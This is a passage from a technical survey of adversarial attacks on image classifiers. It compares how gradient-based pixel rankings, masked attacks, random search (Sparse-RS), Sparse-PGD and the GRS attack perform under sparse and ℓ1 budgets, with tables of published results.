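None of these studies tests order and region size separately. XSub has no random control, SPARC changes the regions, the order and the budget at once, and Saliency Attack's comparison varies the region but not the order within it. They also do not compare their attacks with Sparse-RS, the standard random-search attack for pixel budgets. A direct test would run SPARC with the same superpixels, group sizes and budget but in random order, and let the attack use the queries saved by not ranking for further changes.

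## Limiting or steering a gradient attack toward highly ranked pixels

A white-box attacker can use the gradient to choose how each pixel changes and use a ranking only to choose where the changes go. The ranking can be a hard restriction, where only the top-ranked pixels may change, or a soft preference, where every pixel may change but the attack's objective rewards putting more of the change on top-ranked pixels.

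Limiting an attack to highly ranked pixels, or steering it toward them, can improve its search, because real attacks take a limited number of steps and often miss the best change. Neither method can improve the best possible attack under a given budget. A hard restriction can only remove some of the changes the budget allows, and a soft preference leaves the allowed changes the same.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran ℓ1-APGD, the attack that Croce and Hein designed for ℓ1 budgets, with and without a cap on the change to any single colour value. The cap restricts the size of changes rather than their location, but the same argument applies. Against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap was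 also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack missed some adversarial examples that were within its limits.

Running ℓ1-APGD more times narrowed a similar gap on a ResNet-50. After one run, the attack had succeeded on 88.71% of images without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, the success rates were 92.43% and 94.43%. So when a restriction raises an attack's success rate, the unrestricted search was too weak, and extra restarts might have raised the rate just as much.

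### Masked attacks as a test of attributions

Researchers have mostly used hard restrictions to compare attribution methods rather than to build stronger attacks. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, take the K top-ranked features as a set S and ask how small a change to those features alone can flip the label:

ε(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖₂ that changes the predicted class, with δᵢ = 0 for every feature outside S

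A masked attack estimates this distance. It runs ordinary PGD but resets the change outside S to zero at each step. A binary search finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

The test assumes that small changes to the important features easily flip the label, and that changes to the other features have less effect when the important ones stay fixed. The first assumption fails for contribution scores in the four-pixel example, where an attacker confined to the two pixels with positive contributions needed a change three times as large in ℓ2 norm. Hsieh and colleagues in effect define importance as vulnerability to attack. This definition is debatable as an account of explanation, but it makes their test directly relevant to an attacker.

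The experiments varied K from 5% to 45% of the features and summarised each method by the area under the curve of distances, averaged over 100 images. In the first two columns of results, a lower number means that the top-ranked features are easier to attack. In the last column, the attacker may change only the features outside the top K, so a higher number means that the excluded features were more useful to the attack.

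| Ranking | MNIST, top K only | ImageNet, top K only | ImageNet, all but top K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| BBMP | 176.61 | 158.01 | 21.56 |
| Random | 193.75 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Leave-one-out scores a feature by the effect of blacking it out, and BBMP optimises a mask over the image. When attacks on ImageNet images were restricted to chosen features, random features were slightly easier to attack than those chosen by SHAP or leave-one-out, and far easier than those chosen by BBMP.

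The plain gradient did nearly as well as any other method. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this is because it needs no baseline, but there is a more specific reason in the linear model. If the margin m is linear in the input with weights w, the smallest change to the features in S that reaches the decision boundary has ℓ2 length m/‖w_S‖₂, where w_S contains the weights of those features. Among sets of K features, this length is smallest for the K features with the largest absolute weights, which are the ones gradient saliency selects.

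On ImageNet, however, the advantage was smaller than a linear model would predict. If the model's weights are normally distributed, a rough calculation over the same range of K gives an area about 1.8 times as large for random features as for features ranked by gradient. The measured ratio was 1.23 on ImageNet and 2.11 on MNIST. The MNIST ratio is probably higher than predicted because many of the pixels are in the empty border and have almost no effect. The low ImageNet ratio is consistent with the gradient changing during the attack, but the ranking would also be less accurate if it used signed gradients instead of their magnitudes.

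Hsieh and colleagues developed Greedy-AS, the best method in the table, and it optimises the quantity that the test measures. It runs masked attacks on 5,000 random sets of features, fits a linear regression to the resulting distances, adds the best-scoring 5% of features to S, and repeats. With 100 PGD steps per attack, each round takes at least 500,000 gradient steps. That is a great deal of computation for an attacker to spend on a distance 3% shorter than the gradient's on ImageNet and 10% shorter on MNIST. A simpler version that scored features one at a time got 58.45 on ImageNet, worse than random. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to interactions between features, which cannot be detected by testing each feature alone.

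On MNIST, Greedy-AS selected both black and white pixels. For example, on a handwritten 7 it marked dark areas where extra strokes would turn the digit into a 4 or a 0, while SHAP and leave-one-out mostly marked the digit's own strokes.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that the images altered in this test may not resemble the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised much the same objection to randomly varying the top pixels.

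### Pixels that are enough for a prediction

An explanation can also identify pixels that are sufficient, meaning that the model produces nearly the same output from them and little else. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, SEAMS, which learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels with values near 1 stay as they are, and a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photo replaces the rest. The optimiser keeps the network's output on this composite close to its output on the original, while a penalty keeps the mask small.

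Trędowicz and colleagues then ran PGD on only the top 5% of pixels by each method's ranking, or about 2,500 pixels in a 224×224 photo. They used 100 ImageNet images and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. The table gives the success rates with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, along with results from a separate sufficiency test, which kept the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest from their surroundings, and measured the average probability of the original class. DAVE and LeGrad are attribution methods for vision transformers.

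| Ranking | ViT-B/16: attack success | ViT-B/16: probability kept | DeiT-III: attack success | DeiT-III: probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 74.2% | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 26.0% | 65.9% | 27.3% |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 56.4% | 62.4% | 58.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 14.3% | 56.5% | 13.5% |
| Gradient times input | 97.5% | 27.5% | 61.2% | 29.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 51.0% | 71.8% | 49.6% |

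SEAMS selected the pixels that best preserved the prediction, and on ViT-B/16 they were also the hardest to attack. Trędowicz and colleagues consider this resistance a strength, as a sign that the evidence SEAMS selects is stable. The same result would count against SEAMS in Hsieh and colleagues' test, which scores a ranking higher when its top features are easier to attack. On both networks, integrated gradients was the best of the six methods for choosing pixels to attack.

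The reported percentages are consistent with totals of 81 images for ViT-B/16 and 85 for DeiT-III, rather than 100, so each image accounts for about 1.2 percentage points. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 69 images with SEAMS and 73 with LeGrad, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It succeeded on 80 with integrated gradients, which is a clearer difference from SEAMS.

The test also has no random-pixel control, which matters because random features beat three attribution methods in Hsieh and colleagues' ImageNet results. If a random 5% of pixels gave a success rate of 85% as well, SEAMS would be useless to an attacker, but its pixels would not be unusually resistant to attack. The test omits plain gradient saliency too, although the linear model makes it the natural choice for a small ℓ∞ budget.

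One reason sufficient pixels might be hard to attack is redundancy. In the earlier example with margin max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5, either white pixel guarantees the label alone, so an attacker who can change only one of them cannot succeed. Trędowicz and colleagues give a similar example of a photographed basket of strawberries, where SEAMS tends to mark one or a few berries because those are enough for the prediction. An attack confined to those berries leaves the others unchanged, and they may be enough to keep the label.

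Strong evidence may also survive a small change. A change of 8/255 won't erase a bright, high-contrast object part, even if the network relies on it completely. The attack depends on how fast the margin falls, and it may fall faster in a patch of background where a faint texture raises the score of a rival class. A sufficiency mask can omit that patch because it isn't needed to preserve the original prediction.

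The ranking may also be partly arbitrary. In a separate run on ten images, the masks that preserved ViT-B/16's class probability kept only about 1.5% of the image. If the masks in the attack test were similar, SEAMS had given values near zero to most of the pixels in the top 5%.

Across the six methods, sufficiency doesn't reliably predict the outcome of the attack, so whether a ranking helps an attack has to be tested by running one. SmoothGrad's top pixels preserved the prediction worst on both networks. Yet on DeiT-III, attacking them had the same success rate at 8/255 as attacking SEAMS's top pixels, and the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded was lower for SmoothGrad (4/255 compared with 8/255).

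### Steering the change with a clean-gradient map

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, test the soft version. Their attack has to divide a fixed total change among the pixels, with a limit on how much each can take. A change δ is allowed if

- the average change, ‖δ‖₁/D, is at most b = 4/255, where D is the number of colour values in the image;
- each value changes by at most its own cap Eᵢ;
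- the result is a valid image.

The caps are random and independent of the model, with a mean of 12/255 and a spread of 2/255. The three colour values of a pixel share one cap. Because the average cap is three times the average change, the budget is enough to push about a third of the values to their caps. In a linear model, the best attack would change only the third with the largest weights, so a ranking by gradient size is clearly useful here.

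The map comes from a single gradient on the clean image. For each pixel, Shirian and Vadaei average the absolute derivatives of the correct class's logit over the three colours. They trim the most extreme scores, then rescale the map so that its mean is 1. The result M is ordinary gradient saliency, and the attack never updates it. The attack then maximises

cross-entropy + λ · R, where R = (1/Db) · Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

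with a slightly smoothed version of the absolute value. A pixel with M = 3 earns a bonus for every unit of change, and a pixel with M = 0.5 pays a penalty. Subtracting 1 is what Shirian and Vadaei call centring. Without it, the attack would earn a bonus for changing any pixel, and the map would express a much weaker preference between them.

The search starts with a random change to the image and takes 50 steps. Each step follows the sign of the accumulated gradient, and the attack then adjusts the change to fit the caps, the valid range and the total budget. λ, chosen on 100 separate images per dataset, is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.2 for ImageNet.

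The three baselines used the same images, caps and budget as the guided attack, and started from the same random change where possible. Two were versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with AutoAttack's scale-free margin loss. The third, PMA, used the margin between class probabilities. All ten models had defences against adversarial examples. The last column gives the share of the guided attack's total change that fell in the map's top tenth of pixels.

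| Dataset and model | Best baseline | With map | Gain (points) | Share in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 10.28% | 17.98% | 7.70 | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 12.80% | 20.25% | 7.45 | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | 17.03% | 22.52% | 5.49 | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.44% | 35.41% | 6.97 | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-S12 | 30.83% | 33.35% | 2.52 | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 25.38% | 32.53% | 7.15 | 26.2% |
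| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 27.00% | 42.90% | 15.90 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, Peng and others | 37.20% | 54.90% | 17.70 | 20.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 34.10% | 44.00% | 9.90 | 19.4% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 28.20% | 36.00% | 7.80 | 19.2% |

The guided attack did better on every model, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points, and none of the gains is plausibly due to chance. It used no more of the total budget than the baselines, but it made larger changes to individual values, and its images scored worse on standard measures of visual similarity.

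The baselines placed 10.6% to 11.3% of their change in the top tenth of pixels, barely more than the 10% an even spread would place there. With caps averaging 12/255, at most about 30% of the change could fit in those pixels. The guided attack came very close to that limit on the two convolutional CIFAR-10 models, so its "soft" preference filled the top-ranked pixels almost as completely as a hard rule would have.

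### How much of the gain comes from the ranking

This study has better controls than most work on explanation-guided attacks. Shirian and Vadaei reran the attack on one model per dataset with the map removed, shuffled, inverted, smoothed or left uncentred. They used 1,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 500 for ImageNet.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
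| Real, uncentred | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Shuffled | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Real | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map has the same values as the real one in random places, so it contains no information about which pixels matter. It still raised success by 4 to 5 points. On CIFAR-10, the real map added 9.4 points over no map and 5.4 over the shuffled map, so the ranking accounts for 57% of the gain. The share is 69% on CIFAR-100 and 59% on ImageNet. Five different shuffles gave nearly identical results, so the choice of shuffle made little difference. However, Shirian and Vadaei chose the weight λ for the real map and report no separate tuning for the shuffled one. The shuffled map might do better with a different weight, in which case the ranking's true share could be somewhat lower.

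The formula suggests that even a meaningless map helps by removing changes to many pixels that do little for the attack, which frees budget for others. Where M is below 1, the penalty shrinks a pixel's change toward zero unless the gradient of the loss is strong enough to counteract it. In a linear model, a meaningless map wouldn't help, because moving change from one random set of pixels to another gains nothing on average. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the shuffled map raised the share of the change in the truly top-ranked tenth of pixels from 10.7% to 13.7%, although the map couldn't identify those pixels.

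The uncentred map's poor results have a similar explanation. The bonus depends on the size of a change, not its direction, so it pushes each change further in its current direction. For some pixels, that is the random direction in which the search began. If every pixel gets a bonus, the attack may keep many changes that the loss would have reversed.

The results for the inverted map are harder to explain. Because it favours the least sensitive pixels, it should do worse than a shuffled map. It did on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it did just as well, even though it put only 8.2% of the change in the top tenth of pixels. The location of the change therefore can't fully explain how well the attack works on CIFAR-10.

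Smoothing the map lowered the attack's performance by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.6 on ImageNet. The attack seems to depend more on the right regions than on the exact order of single pixels, especially in large photos.

Too much weight on the map makes the attack worse:

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 success | 10.2% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 14.7% |
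| CIFAR-10 share in top tenth | 10.7% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| ImageNet success | 24.0% | 32.6% | 36.8% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 41.0% |

When the attribution map's weight, λ, rose from 0.35 to 1, the CIFAR-10 attack lost 5.9 points, while the share of the change that fell in the top-ranked tenth of pixels rose by only 2 points. The top-ranked pixels had already been changed by nearly as much as the attack allowed, so extra weight could hardly improve where the change went. But it could still make the attack brighten a pixel that the loss gradient would have darkened, or the reverse. On ImageNet the best weight was 0.75, well above the 0.2 that Shirian and Vadaei had fixed in advance, so their ImageNet results understate how much the map can help the attack.

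Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations. The map raised success rates by 6 to 17 points with all four loss functions tested. Removing one attack step to offset computing the map's gradient did not change the success rates, and neither did giving every pixel the same cap.

### A stronger attack without the map

All three baselines spread their changes almost evenly, which suits an ℓ∞ budget but uses an ℓ1 budget inefficiently. Shirian and Vadaei also adapted two attacks designed for ℓ1 budgets, ℓ1-APGD and FMN, to the same caps and total. FMN searches for the smallest successful change.

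| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | ImageNet, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 10.28% | 25.38% | 28.20% |
| With map | 17.98% | 32.53% | 36.00% |
| Adapted FMN | 22.88% | 43.23% | 16.50% |
| Adapted ℓ1-APGD | 32.55% | 49.19% | 69.00% |

ℓ1-APGD did much better than the guided attack on all three models. The map closed 35%, 30% and 19% of the gap between the best baseline and ℓ1-APGD. Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge this, and claim only that guidance improves the kinds of attack they matched it with.

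Without caps, the gap was even wider on the two CIFAR models. On the CIFAR-10 model, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 84.03% of images with a total change of 12, while the guided attack succeeded on 18.01% with a budget that allowed a total change of about 48. On ImageNet, the gap shrank to 5 points (44.50% for ℓ1-APGD and 39.50% for the guided attack), but the guided attack's total budget there was dozens of times as large as ℓ1-APGD's.

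ℓ1-APGD doesn't do without a ranking. At each step it moves only the values with the largest entries in the current gradient, so it has an updated ranking built into its steps. The guided attack takes sign steps, which discard the sizes of the gradient's entries, and then recovers some of that information from a map of the clean image. Much of the map's benefit may therefore come from repairing a step that was wrong for the budget. Adding the map to ℓ1-APGD would show whether it contributes anything more, but Shirian and Vadaei don't report trying this.

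### When concentrating the change matters

A ranking should help most when an attack needs large changes in a few places. In their study of concentration, Shirian and colleagues tested how often attacks need such changes. They kept the total ℓ1 budget fixed and tightened the cap on the change to each colour value from 1 (no cap) to 2/255, looking for the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. They tested ℓ1-APGD, FMN and SLIDE, which changes only the 1% of values with the largest gradient magnitudes at each step.

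On ordinary models, large changes were mostly unnecessary. In all 18 combinations of attack and model, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough, and the median cap was 8/255. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 89.03% of images without a cap and 84.99% with a cap of 4/255.

Results were more mixed for adversarially trained models, with a median cap of 64/255 over eight combinations. A cap of 32/255 still worked on a model trained against ℓ1 attacks. But no tested cap kept 95% of ℓ1-APGD's success on two XCiT transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. This makes sense because ℓ∞ training teaches a model to resist small changes spread over the whole image, which leaves it easier to attack with large changes to a few values. SLIDE kept its success on the ImageNet XCiT with a cap of 4/255, so the result also depends on the attack.

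Shirian and Vadaei's CIFAR figures for ℓ1-APGD are consistent with this. On the CIFAR-10 model, its success fell from 84.03% with a total budget of 12 and no caps to 32.55% with a budget of about 48 and caps averaging 12/255. They warn against attributing the drop to the caps, because the budgets differ. But the larger budget should have helped the capped attack, so the drop probably understates how much the caps reduced its success. On ImageNet, where the capped attack had a far larger budget, its success rose from 44.50% to 69.00%.

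The cap has to apply during the search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 92.21% of images when it respected a cap of 16/255 throughout, but on only 46.72% when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished perturbation to the same cap. For FMN, the figures were 91.94% and 3.83%. An attack that applies the cap as it searches can move the perturbation elsewhere, while clipping discards part of it. The same problem affects tests that build a perturbation on the whole image and then keep only the part in top-ranked regions, as Hoedt and colleagues did. Such tests probably underestimate how vulnerable those regions are, and a masked attack measures this better.

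An attack can spread its changes over more pixels and still concentrate them on a small part of the image. Shirian and colleagues measure spread by ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals the number of changed values when all the changes are the same size. For successful ℓ1-APGD attacks on the ResNet-50 with a cap of 4/255, the median was about 1,770 out of 150,528 values, compared with 215 for uncapped attacks with the same total change. That is about eight times as many values, but still only roughly 1% of the image. On ordinary models, then, an ℓ1 attacker doesn't need large changes to single pixels, but the choice of pixels may still matter.

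## How well a gradient ranking predicts the effect of changing a pixel

An attacker who can change only a limited number of pixels needs a ranking that predicts the effect of moving each pixel to the edge of its colour range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts this effect on 17 networks, partway through real attacks, and used the results to design a new attack. The paper limits how many pixels can change, rather than how many colour values.

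### Gradient search and random search

Most attacks that may change at most k pixels either follow the gradient or ignore it. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proposed one of each kind. PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step on the whole image, keeps the changes to roughly the k pixels that changed most, and restores the rest. CornerSearch uses no gradients and instead tries each pixel of the clean image at the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1. It sorts these single-pixel changes by their measured effect on the class scores, then tests random combinations drawn mostly from the top of the list.

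*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that uses random search and needs no ranking of pixels. It starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels, again with random colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Croce and colleagues compared these attacks on ImageNet photos. Each attack could change up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a photo. They also included a version of the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) that ranks pixels by the gradient of cross-entropy. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

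| Attack | How it chooses pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Exact gradient | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| JSMA | Gradient estimated from queries | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| CornerSearch | Measured effect of each pixel | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| PGD₀ | Gradient steps | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| Sparse-RS | At random, keeping improvements | 1.8% | 4.2% |

The attack that followed the gradient ranking most literally did worst. It did better with a rough estimate of the gradient than with the exact one, perhaps because errors in the estimate spread its choices over more pixels. More surprisingly, CornerSearch did worse than Sparse-RS, a random search, even though CornerSearch ranks pixels by their true effects and used up to 600,000 queries per photo, while Sparse-RS used at most 10,000. An inaccurate gradient can't explain this result. A possible reason is that CornerSearch ranks single changes to the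 clean image, and the 50 best single changes may not make the best combination.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes a stronger gradient attack that stores a possible change and a score for every pixel, and applies the changes only at the k pixels with the highest scores. Each step adjusts the changes by the sign of the gradient, and the scores by the gradient multiplied by each pixel's change. The scores build up over many steps, so they are in effect a gradient ranking that also reflects earlier steps. If the top k pixels stay the same for three steps and the attack hasn't succeeded, it draws new random scores. The projected version adjusts only the changes it is currently applying, while the unprojected version adjusts them all.

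Zhong and Liu found that sparse PGD beat Sparse-RS on some networks and lost to it on others, so they combined the two attacks. Their sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions of sparse PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each, and succeeds on an image if any of the three does.

The attack by Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest number of changed colour values. Because a count has no useful gradient, they replace it with a smooth approximation:

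Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Each term in the sum is close to 1 for a large change and equals 0 for no change. The attack uses gradient descent to lower the margin and the sum together, and resets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier misclassifies the image and lowers it otherwise.

### Proposals and acceptance rules

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes all these attacks as local searches that keep a current set of changed pixels and their values. At each step, the attack proposes a new set, and an acceptance rule determines whether it replaces the current one. Sparse PGD uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only improvements.

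A calculation in the paper shows how much the acceptance rule can matter when the gradient is useless. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them are worth changing, and the attack succeeds once its set of 20 changed pixels includes ten of those 50. An attack that accepts every proposal needs about 70 million steps, because it has to get all ten at once by luck. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300, because it never discards a useful pixel.

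The calculation assumes that the effects of different pixels add up. The paper tested this by comparing the effect of a swap with the summed effects of its two halves, changing one pixel and restoring another. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on every network. This supports the assumption for single swaps, though small departures from it could build up over 20 or 50 changes.

### The error of a full pixel change

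The linear prediction for changing one pixel is g·v, where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel's three colour values and v is the change in those values. The error is at most λ‖v‖²/2, where λ limits how fast g changes as the colour values change. The earlier bound of 3λ/2 is the largest value of this expression, reached when all three values change by their full range. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most about 1/32 of its range, which makes the predicted effect about 32 times smaller than for a full-range change and the error bound about 1,000 times smaller. A gradient ranking can therefore be reliable for small changes but unreliable for full-range changes to the same image.

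Choosing a pixel's new colour should be easier than choosing the pixel. The attacker needs only the signs of three numbers to choose a colour, but has to compare thousands of uncertain predictions to choose a pixel. The paper proves that the colour suggested by the signs lowers the margin by at least

(|g_red| + |g_green| + |g_blue|)/2 − 3λ

more than a random extreme colour does on average. If λ is large, this number is negative and guarantees nothing. Common networks are also only smooth in pieces, so the bounds mainly suggest what to measure.

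### Measurements during an attack

To test the predictions, the paper ran a preliminary version of its attack and paused it shortly before step 100 and again before step 1,000. At each pause, it used 64 images that the attack had not yet broken and measured the true effect of changing each unchanged pixel to the colour suggested by the gradient, and of restoring each changed pixel. It then compared the true order with the predicted order by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the exact reverse.

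The table gives selected results from before step 1,000. The last column shows how often the suggested colour was the best of the eight extremes, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The adversarially trained models Salman, Wong, Gowal and Rade are named after their papers' first authors. The sAT and sTRADES models learned from images altered by sparse PGD, a sparse attack.

| Network | Pixels to add | Pixels to restore | Best colour |
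|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal (ℓ∞) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, Rade (ℓ2) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.24 | −0.15 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.17 | −0.14 | 11% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, undefended | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, Salman | 0.07 | 0.64 | 18% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Wong | 0.12 | 0.64 | 19% |

On the four adversarially trained ImageNet models, the correlation was 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add and 0.63 to 0.65 for pixels to restore. The different sizes of the two lists may explain part of this gap. An attacker has about 50,000 pixels to choose from when adding, and most have almost no effect, so the order among them is largely noise. When restoring, the attacker chooses among only the k changed pixels, which the search has already selected for their effects.

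The gradient's predictions were worse for the top-ranked pixels, which matter more to an attacker. On the Salman ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% (about 50 pixels per photo) would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. On the Wong ResNet-50, the predicted fall was 0.079 and the actual effect was a rise of 0.053. Adding one of these pixels hurt the attack more than adding a typical low-ranked pixel did. An attacker who changed the top-ranked pixels at this point would usually have raised the margin.

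On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top-ranked pixels helped, but much less than predicted. The predicted falls were 0.46 and 0.56, and the actual falls were 0.07 and 0.11.

Adversarial training doesn't fully explain the poor rankings, because they also occurred on undefended networks. For pixels to add, the correlation was negative on the undefended ImageNet network and zero on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. The paper stresses the reversed order on the two models trained against sparse attacks.

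These measurements may understate how well a gradient ranking works at the start of an attack. By step 1,000 the search has already used many of the best pixels, and the attack has succeeded on the images where the gradient worked well, so those images are no longer included. The acceptance rates also suggest that the ranking works better early on. On the nine CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, the search accepted gradient-guided proposals 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's proposals before step 100, but 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. Much of this advantage came from better colours. When both kinds of proposal used the suggested colours, choosing the pixels by gradient raised the acceptance rate before step 1,000 by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

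### When training makes the ranking useless

Sparse PGD uses the gradient to choose which pixels to change, so models trained against it may have learned to resist changes specifically to pixels chosen this way. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, give an extreme example. To save time, they trained a CIFAR-10 network against sparse PGD with one step instead of 20. The one-step attack raised the network's accuracy from 77.5% on clean images to 90.4%, but Sparse-AutoAttack, with the same budget of 20 pixels, reduced it to 0.0%.

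Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack changed the wrong pixels, rather than changing the right pixels too much. When they shrank the changes, the network's accuracy was lowest at a fifth of full size, but it was still 69.1%. The successful changes found by sparse-AutoAttack were also far from the one-step changes in ℓ0 distance. Zhong and colleagues also argue that sparse attacks make the training loss unusually rough as a function of the network's parameters, but this does not show how the margin varies from pixel to pixel.

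### GRS: following the ranking loosely

The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is called Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS. It works as follows:

1. Give k random pixels random values.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered image. Score each unchanged pixel by its attainable gain, and each changed pixel by −g·v, its estimated contribution to lowering the margin so far.
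3. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, with a mild preference for high scores. Draw the same number of changed pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for low scores.
4. Give the new pixels the extreme colours that the signs of the gradient suggest.
5. Run the classifier. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap and return to step 2. If not, undo the swap and draw other pixels, leaving out those already tried since the last successful swap.

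The attack stops when the label changes or after 10,000 steps. It begins by swapping 80% of its pixels at a time and ends by swapping one or two. The score for restoring pixels is essentially the one Carlini and Wagner used in their ℓ0 attack.

The attack draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. A lower temperature T favors high-scoring pixels more strongly. GRS uses T = 4 when adding pixels, which makes a pixel four standard deviations above average 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. With T = 1, it would be 55 times as likely. When restoring pixels, GRS uses T = 1 but favors low-scoring ones.

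These temperatures were chosen by testing variants on 500 ImageNet photos not used in the final comparison. The table gives robust accuracy with 50 pixels for three ways of choosing which pixels to add. The rest of the attack was the same in each case.

| How GRS chooses pixels to add | Salman ResNet-50 | Wong ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking closely (T = 1) | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Follow it loosely (T = 4) | 7.4% | 7.8% |
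| Ignore it | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Following the ranking closely was clearly worse than ignoring it. On these networks, a few pixels have extreme scores, so an attack with a low temperature proposes the same few pixels much of the time. Even at T = 4, the top 1% of pixels get about a fifth of the draws. Following the ranking loosely was better than ignoring it, but only by seven photos on one network and one on the other.

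### What each use of the gradient adds

The paper also reports results with parts of the attack removed one at a time. The table gives robust accuracy with 20 pixels on three CIFAR-10 networks. The first four rows use an earlier version of GRS, which performed about as well as the final one on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Gowal (ℓ∞) | Sehwag (ℓ2) | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GRS | 4.3% | 6.3% | 58.0% |
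| Random pixels | 4.8% | 7.6% | 59.1% |
| Random colours | 5.4% | 8.8% | 60.3% |
| No use of the gradient | 7.5% | 12.2% | 61.8% |
| Final GRS, accepting every proposal | 26.1% | 24.4% | 87.2% |

Checking each proposal made by far the biggest difference. Across five CIFAR-10 tests and five ImageNet networks, the attack failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images when it accepted every proposal. On CIFAR-10, choosing colours at random raised the failure rate by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The gradient is therefore less useful for ranking pixels than for choosing colours, as the theory suggested.

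The drop in performance from choosing pixels at random may understate how much the ranking contributes. On all three networks in the table, removing all use of the gradient caused a larger drop than the sum of the separate drops from random pixels and random colours. A search with 10,000 steps also has many chances to correct poor choices. Shirian and Vadaei's real map beat a shuffled one by 5 to 10 points, but in an attack that took only 50 steps and never rejected a step. Zhong and Liu likewise found that sparse PGD's lead over Sparse-RS was largest below about 1,000 steps. A ranking seems to help most when an attack has few chances to correct its mistakes.

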